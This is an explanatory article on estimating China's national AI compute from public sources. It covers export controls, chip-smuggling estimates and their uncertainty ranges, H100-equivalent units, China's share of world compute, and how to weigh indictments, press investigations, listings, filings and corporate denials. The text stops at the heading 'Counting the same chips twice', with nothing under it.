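# Estimating national AI compute from public data: wide ranges, calibration and conflicting sources

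## What national AI compute is and why it has to be estimated

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Writers use "national AI compute" to mean the capacity inside a country's borders, the capacity its companies own, or all the capacity those companies can use, including machines they rent abroad. For China, the highest of the resulting figures is almost three times the lowest.

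No public register holds these numbers, so researchers estimate them from company accounts, customs data, court papers and press investigations, and usually publish a range instead of a count. The best-documented estimates are for China, because the United States has restricted chip sales there since 2022, and it is hard to judge whether the restrictions work without some idea of how many chips China has.

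### The US export controls on China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on arithmetic performance and on network bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data. The limits covered the A100, which the American chip designer Nvidia had released in 2020. Nvidia then made versions of the A100 and its successor, the H100, for the Chinese market. These chips, the A800 and H800, had roughly the same arithmetic performance as the originals but slower networking. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the Commerce Department restricted those chips too in October 2023.

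Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic performance of the H200 (an upgraded H100) and unusually fast memory. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 too. Washington lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports itself, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.)

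US policy has since loosened and tightened again. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists conditions including testing in the US, a 25% tariff, and a cap on Chinese shipments at half the quantity that goes to US customers. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July 2026. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to Chinese customers for the quarter to 25 October, but announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping.

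The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government issued rules on 16 November against advanced US chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. According to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), data centres anywhere in the world have needed a licence since 19 November to rent larger amounts of capacity on US chips to companies headquartered in China.

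These dates determine which chips to count as smuggled. An A800 bought from Nvidia in September 2023 was an ordinary purchase, but one that arrived without a licence in early 2024 was smuggled.

### Why there is no public count

Chip sellers publish revenue, but often without enough detail to count chips. Cloud companies publish even less, and smugglers hide their sales. Nvidia's $2.4 billion covers a whole generation of products, and the company did not disclose how much of it came from the H200. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made cloud providers identify their customers. ChinaTalk argues that a better count would require the government to put that rule into effect.

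Official records are of limited help. In November 2026 a House committee released data on export licences. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the data show the Bureau had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese-linked companies by 11 May, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Even chips that have shipped may not have reached mainland China. That November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for them to enter the mainland. Their combined computing power roughly equals Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, so including or excluding them could change a national total by about as much as including or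 excluding all the smuggled chips.

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on China's computing clusters as a lower bound because the data cover only verified systems. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). The reader doesn't give the numerical precision behind that figure. Chips run roughly twice as fast each time the precision halves, so reaching 1,590,000 petaflops would take about twice as much hardware with 16-bit arithmetic as with 8-bit.

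Three independent attempts to fill the gap recur throughout what follows.

- Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024.
- ChinaTalk's April 2026 article estimated all the compute that China can use, with smuggled chips as one component.
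- Epoch AI's report, also from April 2026, estimated the computing power that smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

The estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are not fully independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 smuggling figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI modelled part of its estimate on the CNAS method.

### How to read an uncertain number

One small input to Epoch AI's model is the number of dealers selling smuggled chips inside China in 2024. Following CNAS, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 38 to 150. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value (many sources call it a confidence interval). The interval ratio is the upper end divided by the lower end, here 150/38, or about 3.9.

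Epoch AI models the number of dealers with a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that cannot be negative and that an estimator may have wrong by some factor rather than by a fixed amount. The true value is as likely to be more than double the central guess as less than half of it. The central guess is the median, which the estimator thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. For a log-normal distribution, the median is the square root of the two ends of the interval multiplied together, so √(38 × 150), or about 75 dealers. The midpoint of the interval, 94, would be too high, and so would the mean, about 82, because a few very large values pull it up.

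The width of the distribution is its log standard deviation, σ. On a bell curve the 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the centre, so the 90% interval spans 3.29 of them. For an interval from L to U,

σ = ln(U/L) / 3.29

which here gives ln(3.9)/3.29, or about 0.42. Raising e to that power turns it back into a factor, about 1.5. So the model puts roughly a two-thirds chance on the true number of dealers lying within a factor of 1.5 of the median, between 50 and 115.

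The same arithmetic lets us compare the widths of the published ranges, although the estimates still measure different things. The last column treats each estimate as log-normal, which is only approximately right. Three of the rows use the unit H100e, which means "equivalent to one Nvidia H100".

| Estimate | Quantity | Median | 90% interval | Interval ratio | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 | 40 | 1.12 |
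| ChinaTalk | H100e smuggled, cumulative | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 7.0 | 0.59 |
| Epoch AI | H100e smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 5.5 | 0.52 |
| ChinaTalk | H100e that China can use | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 2.7 | 0.30 |

A narrow interval is better than a wide one only if the estimator is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Over many estimates, about nine in ten of its 90% intervals should contain the true value. One interval is not enough to check this. If the true number of chips smuggled in 2024 turned out to be 900,000, CNAS might have been overconfident, or this might be one of the roughly one in ten cases in which a calibrated estimator's 90% interval misses the true value.

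### Fixing the quantity

The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates of chip smuggling measure different things, so their medians can't be compared directly. CNAS counts chips smuggled in one year, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI counts computing power smuggled through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. When Epoch AI converts both to chips smuggled in 2024, the medians are 136,000 and 169,000, so most of the apparent disagreement came from the difference in definition.

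The choice between chips and H100e matters because chips differ so much. To convert, Epoch AI takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second / H100's)

"Dense" means without a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit performance. ChinaTalk's totals use conversion figures of about 0.32 H100e for an A100, 0.15 for an H20, 0.77 for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 2.5 for Nvidia's newer B200.

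Trends can look different when measured in chips and in H100e. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of chips smuggled per year rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000. Their computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e, because smugglers had moved on to B200s and similar chips. Converting between the units also introduces errors. ChinaTalk assumed that the chips in the CNAS estimate were nearly all H100s and H200s, so it counted 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e. Epoch AI reads the CNAS model as containing about a third A100s, so it converts the same chips to 103,000 H100e.

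A country's compute can be counted by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that ChinaTalk associates with ByteDance (the Chinese owner of TikTok) and the American cloud company Oracle would count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership if Oracle owns the chips, and Chinese by use if ByteDance runs its models there. All three counts are valid, and the choice depends on the question. Location is the relevant measure for studying electricity grids or what a government could seize, while use is the relevant one for estimating what Chinese developers can train. Use is also the hardest to observe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because so many systems are available through the cloud, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks ownership, not usage.

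An estimate of a compute stock also needs a date. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e dates from April 2026. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the figure at 4.6 million and projected 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Both totals include domestic, legally imported, smuggled and rented compute. Different people produced them by different methods, so the gap between them does not measure six months' growth. Some of the gap is surely growth, though, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

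ChinaTalk does not deduct chips that have worn out, but that growth makes the omission less serious. The A100s and A800s, the oldest Nvidia chips in its tally, amount to only about 100,000 H100e combined, so the total would fall by less than 4% even if all of them had failed. Newer chips fail too, and nobody has published a failure rate for China. Delivered chips can also take weeks or months to come online.

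### China's share of world compute

All of these choices affect estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute, an often-quoted figure. Published values range from 5% to 15%.

The lowest comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, measured in H100e. Epoch AI counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that reached mainland customers through official channels. It leaves out smuggled chips and anything Chinese companies rent offshore.

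Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share at around 11%. It cites the same Epoch AI database but measures in gigawatts of electrical power. A footnote explains that the same chips give a share of 11.5% in gigawatts and about 5% in H100e, because Chinese hardware does less computing per watt. The H20s in the Chinese total presumably widen the gap as well, since Nvidia deliberately reduced their performance on the arithmetic that H100e measures. Europe 2031 argues that gigawatts are more useful for energy planning and that the choice of unit makes little difference when comparing Europe with the US, which use the same hardware. When the comparison includes China, however, using gigawatts instead of H100e more than doubles China's share.

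The 15% figure is older and comes from a different kind of evidence, Epoch AI's list of known clusters of AI chips. In May 2025, China contained 15% of the listed clusters' combined performance, and the United States contained about three-quarters. This share is by location, but that probably explains little of the difference from 5%, because Epoch AI thinks that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China. The date explains some of it, since China's share has been falling. Much of the rest may come from the list itself, which covers only part of the world's clusters and may miss different fractions in different countries. The Federal Reserve's lower bound on the Chinese total is therefore not a lower bound on the Chinese share, which would be too high if the list missed a larger fraction elsewhere.

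ChinaTalk estimates China's share of world AI compute at "about an eighth". It divides the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that China can use by Epoch AI's world total of 20 million, but that gives 14%, or about a seventh. Dividing the ends of ChinaTalk's 90% interval by the same total gives 9% and 24%.

Differences in what they count can explain the gap between Epoch AI's 5% and ChinaTalk's 14% without any real disagreement about the facts, because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal Nvidia and AMD sales and for Huawei largely from Epoch AI. Smuggled chips add a little over 2 percentage points. Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, add about 1 point. Epoch AI's world total covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to its *AI chip sales*. Compute rented abroad adds about 5 points, as much as everything in Epoch AI's count, and is the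 part ChinaTalk is least sure of.

A newer figure falls in between. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, and the United States' share at 72%. In the same data, China's share again depends heavily on the unit. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, citing Epoch AI's work, reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power.

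| China's share | What the share covers | Unit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% (Epoch AI) | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled or rented ones | H100e | End of 2025 |
| About 11% (Europe 2031) | The same chips | Gigawatts | Same database |
| 15% (Epoch AI) | Known clusters located in China | Operations per second | May 2025 |
| About 14% (ChinaTalk) | Everything Chinese companies can use, with smuggled and rented chips | H100e | April 2026 |
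| About 10% (Epoch AI) | Chips that ended up in China | Computing power | 2022 to June 2026 |

ChinaTalk's definition is the relevant one for judging how export controls affect what Chinese developers can do, even though its interval is wide. The 5% figure is more certain but measures something narrower.

### What the H100-equivalent hides

H100e measures a chip's peak calculation speed, which chips usually don't reach in practice. The H20 is the clearest case of the gap between peak speed and performance in use. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought before the April 2025 restriction count as only about 224,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for users.

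The reason is that, to produce each piece of an answer, a chip has to fetch a large part of the model's stored values but does only a few simple calculations with each. The calculating units spend much of their time waiting for data, so memory speed limits how fast the chip can produce answers, and Nvidia had left the H20's memory fast. If an H20 is counted as equal to an H100 for this kind of work, China's legally imported foreign chips come to about 1.7 million H100e instead of 460,000. That increase is larger than either ChinaTalk's or Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled compute.

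H100e can also overstate China's compute, because the unit leaves out strengths that China's chips mostly lack. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* illustrates this with two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, with its best ones tightly connected in a few data centres. The other has about 7 million, mostly weak ones, and must pass data between chips far more often. Passing data between chips is slower than reading it from memory. Eight B200s can read from their own memories at a combined 64 terabytes per second but exchange data with one another at only 14.4. Newer chips can also calculate in 4-bit numbers at roughly double their 8-bit speed, which H100e does not count. According to ChinaTalk, only the country with fewer, stronger chips could train the next generation of leading models.

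In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an alternative for inference, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent is working through a long task, with about 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier material already in memory. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is worth eight H200s on this index, a much bigger advantage than it has in 8-bit operations. Blackwell chips make up half of the world's peak compute but 73% of its capacity for this sort of inference. Export controls keep Blackwells out of China, apart from smuggled ones, so China's share of world capacity could well be lower on this index than when measured in H100e, even though the H20 on its own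 would look better.

The index has problems too. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. H100e at least requires only a data sheet and a chip count. ChinaTalk lists H100e's faults but uses it because it has no better measure.

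## The public evidence and how much weight each kind deserves

Most public knowledge of chip smuggling comes from a dozen cases, which Epoch AI collected for its estimate. Together they involve about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e) that were allegedly diverted or have gone missing.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
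| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 |
| A Shenzhen merchant | 60 | 19 |
| A college student | 6 | 2 |

The first two cases make up nine-tenths of the computing power. So the total depends mostly on how far to trust one American indictment about servers made by the Californian company Supermicro and one press investigation into the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

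### Grading the source apart from the claim

Intelligence analysts in NATO countries give each report two grades. A letter from A to E describes the source, from completely reliable to unreliable. A number from 1 to 5 describes the particular claim, from confirmed by other sources to improbable. An F or a 6 means the analyst can't judge. The system is often called the Admiralty code, after the British naval ministry where it began.

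The two grades can differ a lot. In September 2024 the Financial Times quoted the founder of a Chinese start-up who thought China had more than 100,000 H100s, a figure CNAS cites among its evidence. The newspaper deserves an A or a B, but the founder's figure perhaps only a 3 ("possibly true"), because someone running a start-up can't see into other companies' data centres. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) is the opposite case. It comes from Bot Mutiny, a little-known blog whose letter grade would be an F, but it quotes a government rule and links to the official text, so any reader can confirm the claim in a minute.

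### Indictments and plea deals

Prosecutors can see more of a smuggling operation than almost anyone outside it, because they can force companies to hand over emails and shipping records. In March 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment charging three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors don't name the manufacturer, but most observers take it to be Supermicro, which is not a defendant. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

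News reports often conflate these figures. The pass-through company bought $2.5 billion of servers, but prosecutors explicitly say only that $510 million of them went to China. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, also alleges more vaguely that the company had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that most of them went on to China, which implies an amount between the two figures. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* describes a conspiracy to divert "at least $2.5 billion" of servers, presenting the maximum as a minimum.

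Prosecutors' totals probably err high because a large headline figure benefits them, but the amounts they tie to particular shipments probably err low because they have to prove their charges in court. Court papers also arrive late. The scheme to divert Super Micro servers began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, but anyone who estimated smuggling from indictments in 2025 would have missed it, even though it is the largest known case.

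A guilty plea is stronger evidence than an indictment, since few people admit to serious crimes they didn't commit. But defendants have a strong incentive to admit to no more than prosecutors can prove, so quantities in plea deals probably tend to be too low. Epoch AI takes its figure of 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case from a plea deal.

In the Supermicro case, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, after Epoch AI had published its estimate. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does little to establish the scheme's size, because he would be guilty of the same conspiracies whether $1 billion or $2.5 billion of servers had reached China.

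The other two defendants have not pleaded guilty. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, is awaiting trial, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, is a fugitive. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gives March 2027 as the new date for Liaw's trial, though better-known outlets don't mention the date. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* (UA.News) gives 8 September 2027 as the date of Sun's sentencing. Liaw's trial may produce a firmer figure for the quantity than any now public.

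Other governments are pursuing related cases. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026, reportedly including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). Singapore is investigating purchases of Supermicro servers. In the United States, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*.

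### Investigative journalism

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips Nvidia sells for AI) between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

Some of these figures are probably too low. The import figure is a minimum, and Nvidia, which made the other count, would prefer to find as many chips as possible. Inspectors can also count machines that don't work. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say Sun helped stage thousands of dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection.

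The 50,000 missing chips are not necessarily all in China. Some may have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, and Megaspeed may have sold others legally. IBTimes Australia's *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia* relays a New York Times finding that nearly $2 billion worth of Megaspeed's chips sat in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres that appeared to serve Chinese customers remotely. Renting out capacity this way was legal at the time.

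The official position is just as inconclusive. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 but have not disclosed any charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so sellers need a licence to supply it. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny points out, did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

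Reporters inside China have also interviewed dealers, read sales contracts and seen photographs of the goods. The largest figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips had been smuggled into China over about three months. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents. About $400 million of the sales went through one company, Gate of the Era.

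Earlier reports described a market of many smaller dealers. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

Accounts of individual deals may overstate the number of chips, because dealers like to sound successful and large numbers make better stories. Some accounts can be checked. For example, the broker known as William arranged an order for 2,400 H100s, which was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. Press coverage as a whole surely understates the total, because reporters look into only a few deals and see little of the chips that companies import without a dealer. Estimators correct for the missing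 chips separately, with a detection rate.

### Online listings

CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock averaged around 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 for individual cards. CNAS calculated that this implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

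At 400 to 1,200 chips each, 132 listings would total 53,000 to 158,000 chips. CNAS presumably arrived at 100,000 by assuming that sellers who didn't state their stock had about as much as those who did. This estimate could easily be too high, since sellers with large stocks have more reason to state them.

Sellers have reason to exaggerate, because a large stock makes them look established and a false claim carries almost no risk. Several brokers may advertise the same shipment, or advertise chips they will order only once they have a buyer. On the other hand, the CNAS search was not exhaustive, and large buyers probably don't shop on public marketplaces. Dealers have little reason to hide, though, because selling these chips is legal inside China.

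Even with an accurate stock figure, we wouldn't know how many chips smugglers bring in per year. If dealers sell their whole stock four times a year, a stock of 100,000 means annual sales of 400,000, but if they take two years to sell it, annual sales are 50,000. The listings also don't corroborate the start-up founder's similar figure of more than 100,000 H100s, because he was estimating all the H100s in China, most of which had presumably already been sold.

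Listings are much better evidence that a market exists, and of roughly how many dealers it has, than of how many chips pass through it.

### Chinese procurement records

Chinese universities, ministries and military units publish many of their tenders and contracts. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, studied contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million (C4ADS, 2026). It also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

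These figures are tiny next to the estimates of total smuggling. If Epoch AI's median of 280,000 chips for 2025 is about right, the 56 chips are fewer than one in 2,000 of those that arrived over a similar period. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. Private companies, which are probably the biggest buyers, don't have to publish their contracts. Trade records also miss smuggled chips, since they show only those that smugglers described honestly, and CNAS cites dealers who labelled shipments as tea or toys.

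Procurement records can also lead to overestimates if a researcher counts every restricted chip in them as smuggled. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* includes a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards, but the university had not yet awarded the contract. Any A800s it buys might also be stock from before the October 2023 restrictions. When Reuters reported in 2024 that ten Chinese organisations had acquired restricted chips, an observer told IT Brew (2024) that the organisations might well have bought them before the ban.

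The same caution applies to the largest collection of such records. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. According to Tom's Hardware, the records contain about 500 instances of military units trying to get Nvidia hardware. The records run from 2019 to 2025, so some predate the controls, and a unit that asked for chips may never have received any. WireScreen sells this kind of data and benefits when the findings attract attention, though anyone can check its claims against the original notices.

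A record of a completed purchase is unusually good evidence because the buyer wrote it for its own suppliers and auditors and had no reason to mislead researchers abroad. C4ADS found that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, had awarded a contract for four A100s to a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. This record is almost no help in estimating the national total, but it identifies the buyer, the supplier and the product.

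### Company filings

A company's accounts cover all of its sales, and executives risk prosecution if they misstate them. But accounts record who paid, not where the chips went. Nvidia used to break down its revenue by customers' billing addresses. By that measure, Singapore's share climbed to almost half of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *Why the US Securities and Exchange Commission Is Investigating NVIDIA's Accounting Practices* (2026). Using that share to estimate how many chips were in Singapore, or passed through it to China, would have given a figure that was far too high, because multinational companies often pay through Singapore for equipment they install elsewhere.

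In 2025 Nvidia began classifying revenue by where customers are headquartered, and Singapore disappeared from the breakdown. Nvidia said the new method better reflected the geography of its revenue. Rogelberg (2026), in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, quoted an audit expert who called the timing "curious". The US Securities and Exchange Commission is examining Nvidia's accounting, but it isn't clear whether this change is part of the inquiry. Whatever Nvidia's motive, outsiders lost a figure that measured smuggling poorly but might have shown a sudden change.

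Loan documents can be more revealing, because a lender wants to know exactly which machine it can seize. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two companies in Shanghai had listed restricted Blackwell systems in documents for loans of about $14 million each. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) summarises how the reporters used a public warranty database to trace one rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. It is still unclear whether the US government had authorised the sale, and Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the equipment.

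This is some of the best evidence that Blackwell chips have reached China, because of the serial numbers. But it concerns only a rack of 72 chips and one other server, so it barely changes any estimate of the total.

### Denials and other statements by interested parties

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He was more careful in December 2026, when he told a House committee that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting them, and that to his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any. Committee members said he refused to stand by his earlier statements, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Two days later he told senators he wanted to "get to the bottom of this", as Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia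 wants to ‘get to the bottom’* reports.

To decide how much a denial should count, we can ask how much likelier the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. This is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(statement, if the claim is true) / P(statement, if the claim is false)

Multiplying the odds that we gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds that we should give it afterwards.

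Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that Megaspeed diverted no chips. If it diverted none, Nvidia would almost certainly say so, perhaps with 99% probability. If it did divert some, Nvidia would probably still deny it, perhaps with 95% probability, either to protect its business or because it didn't know. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so Nvidia's denial raises our 50% to only 51%. These probabilities are invented, but any plausible ones give a ratio close to 1.

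This calculation doesn't imply that Nvidia lied, because a company that knows nothing about a diversion will deny it as readily as one that is hiding it. Nvidia appears to have denied diversion at least once while it was happening. Huang made his statement in May 2025, when, according to prosecutors, smugglers were shipping hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Supermicro servers to China. Sun's guilty plea makes it likely that the shipments were real.

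Statements against the speaker's interest deserve much more weight. According to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*, Gigabyte compared serial numbers after Bloomberg's report on the Shanghai servers and confirmed that it had shipped them to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. If there were a 30% chance that Gigabyte would admit to a real shipment and a 1% chance that it would invent one, the likelihood ratio would be 30, which would raise the probability that it shipped the servers from 50% to 97%. The Malaysian detail deserves less weight. Gigabyte would much rather have sold the servers to Malaysia than directly to China, so it would have a motive to name a Malaysian customer even if that were false.

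Actions can be better evidence than statements, but they need the same test. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, turning away a very large customer. But Commerce Department investigators had just asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed, and a cautious company might have stopped selling to Megaspeed whether or not it believed the suspicions. The listing also seems not to have fully cut off Megaspeed's supply. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc 2026) describes Bloomberg's finding that imports continued after Nvidia says it had cut the company off.

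Interested parties also push the numbers up. CNAS uses its estimate to argue for a larger enforcement budget. Culper Research (2026), which published a report on Nvidia in May, tells readers to assume it has a position in any security it covers and may trade immediately after publication. Neither interest makes the evidence false, and CNAS publishes its model, so readers can test it. But taking the midpoint between an advocate's figure and a company's denial wouldn't necessarily cancel out their biases, which may differ in size.

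### Turning a source into a distribution

Epoch AI assigns the Megaspeed case a range of 0 to 50,000 smuggled chips. The evidence supports neither accepting the story and counting all 50,000 nor rejecting it and counting none. Each run of Epoch AI's simulation draws a value from the range, so the results over many runs reflect the whole range.

For the Supermicro case, Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The upper end is everything the pass-through company bought. The lower end is half of that, which fits the allegation that "most" of the servers went to China. Epoch AI uses a relatively narrower range here than in the Megaspeed case because it considers an indictment stronger evidence than investigative reporting.

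It then applies a general accuracy discount to the reports, with a median of 80% and a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. This accounts for false or overstated allegations that the individual ranges don't capture.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much difference these steps make. It uses the middle of the range for the two large cases and leaves the ten small ones unadjusted, although Epoch AI allows for uncertainty in those too.

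| Case | Reported H100e | Range | Middle of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 70,000 to 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 0 to 111,000 | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 28,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Total | 280,000 | 98,000 to 280,000 | 189,000 |

Multiplying 189,000 by the 80% discount factor leaves about 151,000 H100e, a little over half of the reported total. This figure estimates smuggling in known cases only, before any correction for undetected ones.

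The lower end of the Supermicro range is open to question. Counting only the $510 million that prosecutors explicitly say went to China would reduce the estimate for this case to roughly 29,000 H100e. That seems too strict, since the $510 million covers only a few weeks of a scheme that allegedly lasted two years. But a range that starts at $1.25 billion excludes the possibility that "most" was an exaggeration, so the general discount has to account for it.

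Sun's plea is a reason to discount the Supermicro case less than Epoch AI did in April. It isn't a reason to change the range, because it concerns whether the scheme existed, not how much it moved.

Megaspeed has the widest range in the table, so new information about it would be the most useful. The total after the discount would be about 107,000 H100e if Megaspeed diverted no chips, and about 196,000 if all 50,000 missing chips went to China. dpa-AFX's *Nvidia-Affäre* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. Because Megaspeed is paying for the inventory, a finding that chips are missing would be more convincing than a finding that they are all there. A list of serial numbers that outsiders could check would make either finding more convincing.

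### Counting the same chips twice

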